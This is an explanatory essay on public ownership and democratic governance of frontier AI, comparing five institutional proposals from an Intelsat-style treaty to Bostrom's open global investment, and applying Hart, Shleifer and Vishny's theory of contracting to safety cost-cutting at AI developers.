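# Public ownership and democratic governance of frontier AI: the arguments and the evidence

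## What shared, public and democratic would mean for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the organisations and computing power that produce them. A few private companies build these models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Supporters of public ownership want a state, or several states jointly, to own some or all of these models, organisations and computing power. Supporters of democratic governance want the people AI affects to have a say in decisions about it, through elected governments, votes or citizens' panels. Many proposals combine the two aims, though either can exist without the other. Critics expect worse products, slower progress and more power for whoever runs the state.

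The people who build frontier AI now warn about it in public. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed risks including misuse by individuals and states, economic disruption and loss of control of AI systems, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, introducing a bill in June to move half the stock of the biggest AI companies into a public fund. In early December he called AI a "national emergency" on the floor of the US Senate, as The New Republic reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*.

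### What goes into a frontier model, and who owns it

Making a frontier model starts with compute, the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic. A developer gathers data, mostly text, code and images, and runs it through a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, changing them slightly each time until the network predicts the data well. Researchers then train the model further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions. Deployment, which means running the finished model for users, also takes a great deal of compute. *Public AI*, an OECD guest post that gives its contributors' own opinions, divides this work into a stack of three layers (compute, data and models) with applications on top.

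In late 2026 private owners hold most of every layer, but the owners usually differ from layer to layer. Nvidia designs many of the chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. States own a small part of the chip layer. The US government bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own large data centres and rent capacity to other developers, including some whose models compete with their own.

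A public body that wanted to match a frontier developer would need hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic alone has disclosed about $895.4 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, A News reported. Mint cites a Council on Foreign Relations estimate that the US government has spent around $30 billion on company stakes since President Trump's second term began. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic's commitments stretch over years.

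Ownership of the data is less clear. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public AI infrastructure, points out that developers train models on huge numbers of interviews, articles and books, using algorithms that grew out of decades of public research. A public developer would also need researchers, and would have to hire them or contract with the firms that employ them. The company that trains a model usually owns its parameters. Some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The OECD post's examples are the French company Mistral, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

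Cloud companies are also involved in deploying frontier AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, found in Anthropic's prospectus that sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. According to the prospectus, Anthropic has also committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. A government that bought Anthropic outright would inherit that contract and would still be renting the machines.

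### Ownership, control and access

Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic is now a "public company" in the stock-market sense, the first frontier developer to become one. It is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose in its charter. Neither status is public ownership, which requires a state to hold the title. Anthropic is still a useful example because its share structure separates three things that arguments about public AI tend to confuse: who owns a developer, who controls it, and who gets to use what it makes.

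Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. So a state already owns a small stake in a frontier developer, but the stake gives it no control, because all the ordinary voting shares combined carry only 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Owning stock also gives no one the right to use Claude.

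Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, is an example of control without ownership. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the trust holds one special share that has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders hold another special share that carries the remaining 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes, but they also own ordinary stock, so the trust is the clearer example.

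Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, can run and alter their own copy. This gives them access to the model, but no ownership stake in DeepSeek and no say in what the company builds next.

Control can also come from supplying what a developer needs. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, all of it non-voting, yet Anthropic depends on both for chips and customers. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs first. A state with no votes but with data centres that a developer cannot do without might have more influence than a state with voting shares.

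Democratic governance is also distinct from public ownership. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that the administration built its portfolio without congressional approval. If he is right, the stakes are publicly owned but were acquired with little democratic control. An elected legislature that passes a licensing law for AI models, by contrast, exercises democratic control without public ownership.

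Writers use "public AI" to mean different things. In *Policy 101*, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir use a definition centred on ownership, which covers publicly owned and operated layers of the stack, plus regulation of private AI companies like public utilities. In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) mean publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern, though they allow that some versions might run on privately developed models. The OECD post describes six levels of publicness, from a commercial service with some public features to a fully public stack. "Shared" is looser than any of these. Shared AI infrastructure is compute, data, models or services that many parties use under common rules, and a private firm could own all of it.

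### The range of arrangements

| Arrangement | What the state does | What happens to private developers |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | Sets and enforces rules, and owns nothing | They carry on under the rules |
| Public compute | Provides chips and data centres to researchers and smaller developers | They carry on, and some use the public machines |
| Public option | Runs its own AI service | They carry on and compete with it |
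| Government stake | Buys part of a company | They carry on with the state as a shareholder |
| Nationalisation | Takes full ownership and control of private developers | They become state bodies |
| Public consortium | Founds and governs an AI organisation jointly with other states | They carry on or stop, depending on the design |
| Exclusive project | Backs one project with a legal or practical monopoly on frontier development | They join it or leave the frontier |

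Strict regulation of AI companies need not change who owns them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require companies to get authorisation from a new federal department to develop advanced models. The department could also order them to modify a dangerous system or take it offline, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that the bill has not left committee and that Sanders intends to revive it in January.

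Public compute already exists in modest forms, such as the National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States and the European Union's AI Factories. The most obvious form of a public option is a state-run chatbot. Vincent and colleagues describe two others, a national AI agency similar to a national health service and a set of library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models.

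A society can combine these arrangements. The Public AI Network argues that regulation lets a society restrain AI development but not steer it. That understates regulation a little, since a department that can order changes to a model has some control over its direction. But regulators cannot easily bring about a model that no company wants to build. Vincent and colleagues also see a benefit to regulation from public development, because officials who have built and operated AI systems know more about how to regulate them.

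Governments can also move along this range without announcing it. Soft nationalisation is a gradual build-up of government control over private AI developers that stops short of taking them over. A government can do this by requiring companies to report large training runs, placing permanent liaison officers inside them, approving training runs before they start, limiting who may buy access, and taking seats on their boards. Some of these measures have American precedents. The nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and in 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, including the choice of their executives.

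The term is used mainly as a forecast about the United States. The reasoning is that national security worries will keep growing, but seizing such large companies outright would be legally and politically very hard, so officials will use one lesser power after another. No single step need look like nationalisation, but after enough of them, shareholders could legally own a business whose main decisions officials make. How democratic that would be depends on which officials decide, because a security agency negotiating in private answers to voters much less directly than a legislature does.

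### Competing with private developers or replacing them

Much of the disagreement about public AI depends on whether the public body would compete with private developers or replace them. The labels in the table don't always make clear which is meant. A consortium could do either, and a state that nationalised only one company would compete with the others. Even a country that closed down private frontier development at home could still face rivals abroad.

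If the public body competes with private firms, its users can leave, which gives its managers a reason to make it good and limits what a government can do with it. The Public AI Network stresses that a cheap and reliable public provider also gives customers somewhere to go when private firms behave badly. But Vincent and colleagues say that perhaps the biggest risk is that a public system will become irrelevant if it isn't good, or at least competitive with private ones. A careful public developer also does nothing by itself to stop a careless private one. It may even worsen race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to cut safety work in order to finish first.

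A public body that replaces private developers can take its time, at least where it faces no foreign rival. But voters can then no longer judge its performance against theirs, and the most capable systems come under one management. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raise the danger of concentration in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and want a market in which many companies can succeed, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because an exclusive public project would displace it. That interest doesn't weaken the argument, but the argument does need evidence from other sources.

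The OECD post tries to avoid the choice by arguing that public AI should reduce dependence on commercial systems rather than compete with them. Yet it also calls for public money for openly available models as close as possible to the frontier. A free model of that quality would take customers from commercial ones whatever its sponsors intended. The post's other proposal, small models for particular public services, is much more consistent with not competing, but it would leave frontier AI as it is.

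### Six measures of a better outcome

Most of the claims for and against these arrangements concern one of six things:

- Quality: how capable and reliable the AI is for the people who use it.
- Speed: how soon new capabilities arrive.
- Safety: how well the arrangement prevents serious harm from misuse, accidents or loss of human control.
- Spread of power: how many independent people and institutions can direct the most capable systems, or check those who do.
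- Spread of benefits: who gets the use of AI and the income from it.
- Legitimacy: whether the people who live with the decisions have good reason to accept how the decision-makers reached them.

An arrangement can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Safety can conflict with speed. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time while it worked on safety and security, and it says the pause hurt it competitively, according to A News. Wide access spreads benefits, but Vincent and colleagues point out that highly capable models could help people make dangerous substances or find weaknesses in other systems. A service open to everyone therefore has a safety problem that a restricted one does not. Legitimacy can also conflict with safety, since voters may elect a government that wants to race.

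Whether public ownership would be good for the world therefore depends on both the facts and how much weight each measure gets. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade. If he is right, and progress runs at ten times its usual pace throughout that decade, a project that starts one year late would leave the world about nine years of ordinary progress behind at any later point in the decade. Some people would die because they lacked medicines that the faster project would have found. At least in writing, Altman and Brockman rank the measures differently. They "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. Someone who holds that view consistently would accept a long delay for a modest gain in safety. Someone thinking of the patients would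 first want to know how large the gain was. The two could disagree about a public project even if they agreed on exactly how slow and how safe it would be.

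## Five proposed institutions and how each would decide

Most proposals for public AI leave open who would vote and how much each vote would count. The five designs below are more detailed than most, but only one includes enough numbers to work out who would win a vote. Four would put at least some frontier AI under public ownership or control. The fifth, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would leave it with private companies and let investors worldwide buy shares in them. The useful questions about each design are who owns it, who votes and with what weight, who builds the AI, who gets access, whether rivals may exist, and what it costs.

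### An Intelsat for AGI

In *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, drafts a treaty under which several countries would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites, in which members' votes were roughly proportional to their investment.

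MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on AGI development, at least for a short time, and from limits that keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The monopoly would let the developer slow down for a few months at a critical point without a competitor overtaking it.

The treaty has nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying equity. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would own the resulting models. Members could not use more than 10^27 arithmetic operations to train a model unless the organisation approved and inspectors verified that the model could not do much of the work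 of AI research. In his summary, MacAskill describes this as a ban on all frontier training outside the project, which is stricter than his treaty text.

Votes follow equity, of which the US holds 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is for all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Non-founding members can buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies can also buy some of this, but they get no votes.

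Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds, and they include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on the AI's values and behaviour, when to deploy a model, when to release its parameters, and how to amend the treaty. If every share carries a vote, the possible coalitions do as follows:

| Who votes in favour | Share of votes | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
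|---|---|---|---|
| US alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| US and countries holding the reserved 10% | 62% | Passes | Fails |
| US and all eight other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| US and countries that bought the 23% | 75% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The US can therefore pass any ordinary decision alone and block any decision. It needs another 14⅔ percentage points to pass a major decision. The other founders have 15 between them, so if all nine agree they clear the threshold by a third of a point. If one sizeable founder refuses, the US has to find votes outside the founding group. Opponents need more than 33⅓ per cent to stop a major decision. The countries that bought shares and those holding the reserved tenth have 33 per cent together, just short of what they would need to block a major decision that all the founders wanted.

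MacAskill's summary, but not his treaty text, also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to any major decision. That means six of the nine, so the US would need five of the other eight, and any four of them could block a decision. Without this safeguard, the US could join with the countries that bought the 23 per cent and overrule every other founder.

The rule would matter even more in the early years, because MacAskill wants to sell the 23 per cent in stages. If unsold shares don't count, the US would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could amend the treaty alone. It could also do so if companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points. MacAskill also leaves approval of outside training runs off his list of major decisions, so the US could apparently let its own companies train frontier models even if the other members objected.

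The other founders would have some physical protection against this. Half of the computing power would be in the US and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' parameters and give each founder a part. MacAskill admits that the US might refuse the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

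MacAskill argues that the US has reason to join because it would share the costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Other countries could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or to start their own project. He concedes that many of these threats are very unlikely today, and expects them to become credible only if leaders think AGI is close. He does not estimate the project's cost. Countries outside the project that behaved well would receive some of the profits and could buy access to some models, while those that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

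In the Forethought note, MacAskill also compares his plan with a project run by the United Nations. He thinks his plan is more feasible and less likely to stall in the Security Council, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. He worries that, compared with well-regulated private development, it could lead to bureaucracy, bad decisions and too much power in one place.

He writes in a footnote that he is now more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable, for two reasons. He thinks it more likely than before that AI systems improving their own software will speed up progress less dramatically than he had expected. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly in particular, since its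 main purpose is to allow time for safety work during a sudden acceleration.

### A CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution that would try to build trustworthy general-purpose AI and might eventually work at the frontier. The title refers to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The institution would not have a monopoly. Its first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada.

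Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the research, under programme directors who could award grants and choose partners with little interference. ARPA, the US defence agency that created the internet's precursor, works in a similar way. Each director would have three months to refine a plan and defend it before independent experts, then five to seven years to carry it out. In-house teams at a secure central site would do the rest of the research, including training large models and any work that could help attackers. Dividing the research this way would ease a political difficulty, because only one country can host the central site but many will want some of the money. At least a quarter of spending on computing and staff would go to basic research, such as how models work internally.

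National governments would control the institution through a board with one political representative from each member country. The Centre for Future Generations prefers politicians to scientists on the board because AI is already political, and a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. The weight of each country's vote might depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, and a representative of the European Commission might break ties.

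Petropoulos and colleagues leave the voting weights and threshold for the founding countries to negotiate, so nobody can yet tell whether, for example, France and Germany could outvote everyone else. Two groups of independent experts would advise the board, but the board would have no formal outside oversight. Citizens could hold it to account only through their own governments.

Access would depend on how dangerous a model was. The institution would start by publishing its models openly. Once a model was too risky for that, only approved companies could license its parameters to build products. The institution would run the most dangerous models itself and let customers use them under its control.

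Petropoulos and colleagues estimate the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU, the member countries and private partners would pay most of it. Even the higher figure is well below what Anthropic alone must pay for computing within twelve months, so it would not be enough to match a leading developer. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, and that newer training methods give latecomers a chance. They also admit that AI chips last only about four years, after which the institution would need a lot more money.

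Hiring could be just as difficult. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend starting quickly with a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can take both public and private money. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, has this form and was running ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it struggled to recruit specialists, and the EU's auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. Petropoulos and colleagues trace EuroHPC's administrative problems to unclear governance. They want their institution to pay competitive salaries and avoid the hiring restrictions that EuroHPC imposed on itself.

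Some people who want an international treaty on AI think a CERN for AI would be a distraction, because they believe the world lacks political will and enforcement more than research. They think it would really improve safety only if private development paused and the leading companies merged into one laboratory, which they don't expect to happen. In their view, Europe could realistically build only one more laboratory, probably two or three generations behind, and the race would continue. They would rather see governments agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, enforced by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

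This is a good objection to a centre that governments justify mainly as a safety measure. It has less force against the Centre's design, which is also meant to make Europe richer and less dependent on foreign suppliers. Governments can negotiate a treaty while they build a laboratory, although a small group of officials may struggle to do both well. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that an inspection agency could not by itself prevent international crises over AI.

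Some supporters of a CERN for AI have the opposite complaint, that Europe is doing too little. An article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, accuses the Commission of using the CERN name for much weaker programmes. The Centre for Future Generations has endorsed a European "Frontier AI Initiative", in which countries would pool resources to develop more reliable models.

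### An Airbus for AI

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" for countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the UK, which have talented researchers but cannot match the American and Chinese leaders alone. The precedent is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Tan, Jackson and colleagues doubt that a research consortium, such as those in the CERN for AI proposals, could make competitive products, because they think such consortia have the wrong incentives and too little access to capital.

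In 2026, these countries gained a stronger reason to want their own supplier. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government shut down Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model, because of domestic cybersecurity concerns. The government used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice, and allied countries lost access as a side effect. A country with a share in a Public AI Company would still have had a model to use, though probably a weaker one.

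Each country would contribute an organisation already good at some part of AI development. This could be a private company such as Mistral, a public laboratory such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, or a new partnership. The shared company would do the expensive early training, pool computing power and sell access through a single service. The national organisations would then adapt the models to local languages and needs and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues compare the national organisations to national airlines, which all fly Airbus planes but run their own services.

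They don't say who would own the shared company or who would vote. It might be a full merger, a co-operative owned by its members or a loose federation, and they expect the answer to depend on who joins. They do give some rules that would affect how it decides:

- It should start with about four laboratories, because twenty would be too many to coordinate.
- No country should have a permanent quota of the work.
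- Managers should make commercial decisions according to what customers need.
- The company should have clear milestones and a plan to shut down if it misses them.

The second and third rules will be hard to keep. Governments that pay for a project usually want jobs and contracts at home, and Tan and colleagues cite Gaia-X, Europe's troubled cloud computing project, as an example of political interference. Their proposal specifies no voting rule, so a country that didn't get its share of the work would have no agreed way to challenge the decision, and its main leverage would be a threat to leave.

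Supporters also differ on access. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) imagines an Airbus for AI that would give away its basic models as open-source infrastructure. Tan and colleagues see open-source developers as important allies but point out that openness is not a business model. They want the company to earn money, possibly as a regulated utility.

Tan and colleagues estimate the cost of only the first step. They think a team of ten could build a basic product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time. That estimate seems plausible, but the product would show only that the partners could work together and find some customers. Matching the frontier would cost vastly more, and they say that even spending $500 million on a new public data centre would not meaningfully compete with the leading laboratories.

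### Failed companies as national laboratories

The three designs above would each create a new organisation. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) instead proposes that the US government take over the two existing companies if investors abandon them, and split each in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would work like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional ownership and strict rules on what they charge.

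Schneier and Sanders believe such a failure is likely. Models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform similarly, and open and Chinese competitors are only a few months behind and release their models for free. They argue that under public control, the laboratories could be open about their work, use only properly licensed data, and aim to build useful AI instead of trying to replace people with AGI.

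Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded sympathetic to the general idea in 2021. Tan and colleagues quote him recalling that OpenAI had asked for government money before it took on investors, and found no interest. He said that if the country worked in a better way, "this would be a public sector project".

The condition has not been met so far, though it could be later. Schneier and Sanders published their article in August 2026, three months before Anthropic's record share sale. A healthy Anthropic would be extremely expensive to buy and would come with all its computing commitments. A bankrupt one would be much cheaper, and a court could release it from many of its contracts. Schneier and Sanders don't estimate the cost of either purchase.

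Their argument about competition also raises a problem for their plan. If free models are nearly as good as OpenAI's, the government could run one of those and buy nothing. They answer that the companies' scientists and engineers are valuable even if the companies aren't. But they would also cut pay to civil-service levels, and they accept that anyone unhappy with this could leave. Since Google and Meta would presumably still be hiring, the plan depends on many excellent researchers accepting a pay cut rather than moving to a competitor.

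Schneier and Sanders would not restrict other developers, at home or abroad. The two important laboratories in their plan might give up on AGI while others carried on, so the plan might not slow the race much. All they say about voting is that democratic oversight would guide the work. In practice Congress would control the budget, but it could not choose between training runs, and they don't say who would.

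### Private companies with shareholders everywhere

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) presents the main alternative to public ownership. Private companies would build AI powerful enough to transform the economy, the labour market and national security. Investors from every country could buy shares, and the government of the host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies. That government would also promise not to seize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign investors to sell their shares. Foreign states could invest as well, perhaps up to 20 per cent each.

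Bostrom's main reason is that property law already works. Courts, investors and governments understand shares, whereas a new international body would have to establish its authority while AI was changing very fast. Wide ownership should also give powerful people in many countries a personal interest in protecting the company, and give rival states a reason to invest in it instead of racing against it or sabotaging it.

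Shareholders would vote, but some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. Citizens of countries that accept common rules for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders and other key parties. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all of them in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

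Bostrom wrote in 2025 that the existing industry was already fairly close to his model, and Anthropic's stock-market listing has brought the industry closer. But Anthropic's foreign investors share the profits without being able to outvote the founders.

An obvious criticism is that the rich would own most of the shares. Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but compares this with what they would have under the realistic alternatives. A project owned by the US government would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's people, and by his calculation it would be even more unequal than global share ownership. States, charities and pension funds could also buy shares for people who can't afford them. His reply works well against an American national project but is less convincing against MacAskill's treaty, which gives every country in good standing a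 free share of the equity.

The promise not to seize the company is another weak point, because a government that fears for national security may break it. To protect the promise, Bostrom suggests laws and treaties, data centres in several countries, and cryptographic keys held by foreign governments. The American data centres would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval, so two-thirds of them, for example, could shut the data centres down. These keys closely resemble the shutdown switches in MacAskill's treaty, and the US would have the same reasons to refuse them.

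Even a government that respects property can cut off foreigners' access to AI. The Fable 5 shutdown did not change who owned Anthropic, and holding its stock would not have restored anyone's access. Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales and that rivals such as China would then probably keep their own projects. He replies that rivals would have even stronger reasons to keep them if the AI belonged to a closed company or to the US government alone, whereas shares would at least give them some of the profits and a vote.

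Critics can also say that regulation is too slow for AI and that competing companies will cut corners on safety. Bostrom suggests addressing the first problem by placing officials inside the company, setting up a permanent oversight board or even forming a public-private partnership. For the second, he offers a version with a single company, which the government would protect by refusing licences to its rivals and helping it to buy them up. He takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. This flexibility makes his model harder to criticise and to assess, since the version with one protected company has most of the dangers of a monopoly, while the version with several leaves them racing each other.

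Bostrom thinks an international CERN or Intelsat for AI would take a long time to set up, need huge sums from governments and struggle to keep secrets with staff from many countries. It also wouldn't stop anyone else from building AGI unless the states capable of building it agreed to give up their own projects. He suggests that states willing to do that might also be willing to rely on one widely owned company.

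He concedes that China might close its own projects for an organisation that governments run jointly, but not for an American company, however many shares China could buy. He considers either outcome remote at present.

### The five designs compared

| | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | National laboratories and utilities | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Member states and private investors; the US has 52% | A European public body under its member states | Undecided: a merger, co-operative or federation | The US government, with local or regional ownership of data centres | Private and state shareholders worldwide |
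| Who votes, and with what weight? | Member states, by equity; two-thirds for major decisions | Member governments, partly by investment; exact weights undecided | No rule yet | No rule yet; Congress oversees | Shareholders, by class of share |
| Who builds? | Companies under contract | In-house teams, universities and companies | National laboratories and companies together | Staff of the former companies | One or more private companies |
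| Who gets access? | Members, and other countries in good standing | Everyone, for low-risk models; licensees and customers for others | Users in each country, through national services | The public, at regulated prices | Customers, within the host government's rules |
| May rivals exist? | Members need approval above 10^27 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, or only one company, depending on the version |
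| What does it cost? | No figure | €30–35 billion over three years | About $150,000 of computing for a pilot; no full figure | No figure | No figure; investors pay |

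## Economic theory: when public ownership lowers quality and when it protects it

The five designs differ on who should build the AI: public staff, contractors, or companies that answer to shareholders. Governments face the same choice with prisons, schools and rubbish collection, and economists have a theory about it. The most useful version for AI is in *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997), because it analyses what happens when a contract can't cover everything the public wants. Economists call the missing part non-contractible quality. For example, a contract can require an AI developer to run a particular test before releasing a model, but it can't easily require the developer's researchers to take a strange result seriously.

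### What a manager does under each owner

Hart and colleagues imagine one manager who runs a facility, such as a prison, and one official who represents the public. The two agree a price for a basic service. The manager can then put effort into two things. Effort e goes into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i goes into improving the service, which is worth β(i) after any extra expense. Each unit of effort costs the manager one unit of money, so society's gain over the basic service is:

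c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

Both sides can see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so they can't put it in the contract. The manager's choices therefore depend on who owns the facility, because the owner has the right to approve changes to it.

Ideally, the manager would increase each kind of effort until one more unit produced exactly one unit of net benefit. If a prime denotes the change from one more unit of effort, the ideal is c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 for cost-cutting and β′(i) = 1 for improvements.

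A private owner can cut costs without anyone's approval. The owner keeps the whole saving while the public bears the whole loss of quality, so the owner cuts too much, stopping only when c′(e) = 1. To profit from an improvement, however, the owner has to persuade the government to pay more. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally, so the owner invests too little in improvements, stopping when ½β′(i) = 1.

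A public manager needs the official's permission both to cut costs and to improve the service. This protects quality, because the two bargain over the saving minus the harm. But the official can replace the manager and still use part of the manager's idea. Hart and colleagues write λ for the share of the gain that can't be had without the original manager. The two sides split that share equally, so the manager receives only λ/2 of the gain. The conditions become (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1. The manager therefore puts too little effort into both kinds of change. The manager also improves the service less than a private owner would, unless the whole gain depends on keeping the manager (λ = 1).

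It follows that costs are always lower under private ownership, whereas quality could be higher or lower.

### The model with numbers

Suppose that c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½, so that the public manager gets a quarter of any gain. The private owner chooses e = 4 and i = 1. The cuts save 8, the improvements are worth 4 and the effort costs 5, which leaves a gain of 7 before counting the harm from the cuts. If b(e) = 3√e, the harm is 6 and society gains 1. If b(e) = √e, the harm is 2 and society gains 5.

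In both cases, the public manager puts effort of i = ¼ into improvements worth 2, for a net gain of 1.75. The manager makes only small cuts, which add about 0.1 when cutting is very harmful and 1.0 when it isn't. The total gain is about 1.9 in the first case and 2.7 in the second.

| | Cutting does a lot of harm, b = 3√e | Cutting does little harm, b = √e |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal effort | 4.25 | 6.25 |
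| Private owner | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Public manager, λ = ½ | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Public manager, λ = 1 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Public manager, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = ½, public and private ownership tie when cutting destroys about 63 cents' worth of quality for every dollar it saves. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm grows at least in proportion to effort. The square roots break that assumption to keep the arithmetic simple, but the solutions still hold because the net saving has diminishing returns.)

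For an AI developer, e could mean shortening safety tests, giving them less compute, or releasing a model before anyone understands its odd behaviour. In the right-hand column, skimping mostly causes ordinary faults that are cheap to fix. Public ownership would lose almost half of the gain and give users a slightly worse product. In the left-hand column, skimping makes serious accidents noticeably more likely. A public developer does better there, even though its improvements are worth only half as much as the private owner's.

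Frontier AI might be worse than either case. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never does more harm than it saves, though they admit that it can. A company that saved a few million dollars on testing could conceivably cause billions of dollars of damage. If b = 5√e, private ownership leaves society 3 units worse off than the basic service would, while a public manager makes no cuts and leaves society 1.75 units better off.

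The case for public ownership here depends on the official caring about everyone who might be hurt. A real government may care much less about harm to foreigners. If it is racing a rival, it may even want the cuts itself.

The value of λ also matters a great deal. Top AI researchers are hard to replace, so it could be close to 1 in a public laboratory. But this helps only if the laboratory can reward them for good ideas, which the civil-service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose might not allow. If pay rules left no reward for good ideas, the public manager would be in the bottom row of the table, behind the private owner in both columns. That is too pessimistic, because the equations leave out curiosity, ambition and a sense of duty, which also motivate researchers. Still, low pay could weaken the safety case for public ownership.

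### Prisons, weapons and armies

Hart and colleagues built their model with prisons in mind. In 1995 the state of Tennessee compared a private prison with two public ones and rated all three highly. Yet over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones reported 21 and 51. Hart and colleagues treat the difference as only suggestive, because the prisons may have had different reporting practices.

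Their other, clearer example is ESMOR, a company that won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid based on low wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but ESMOR still hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone.

Hart and colleagues favour private design of weapons because a government can specify how a weapon must perform and because invention is very important. But they favour public armed forces because a company that owned nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency or threaten to use them. A government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting against a company, and that might be too late.

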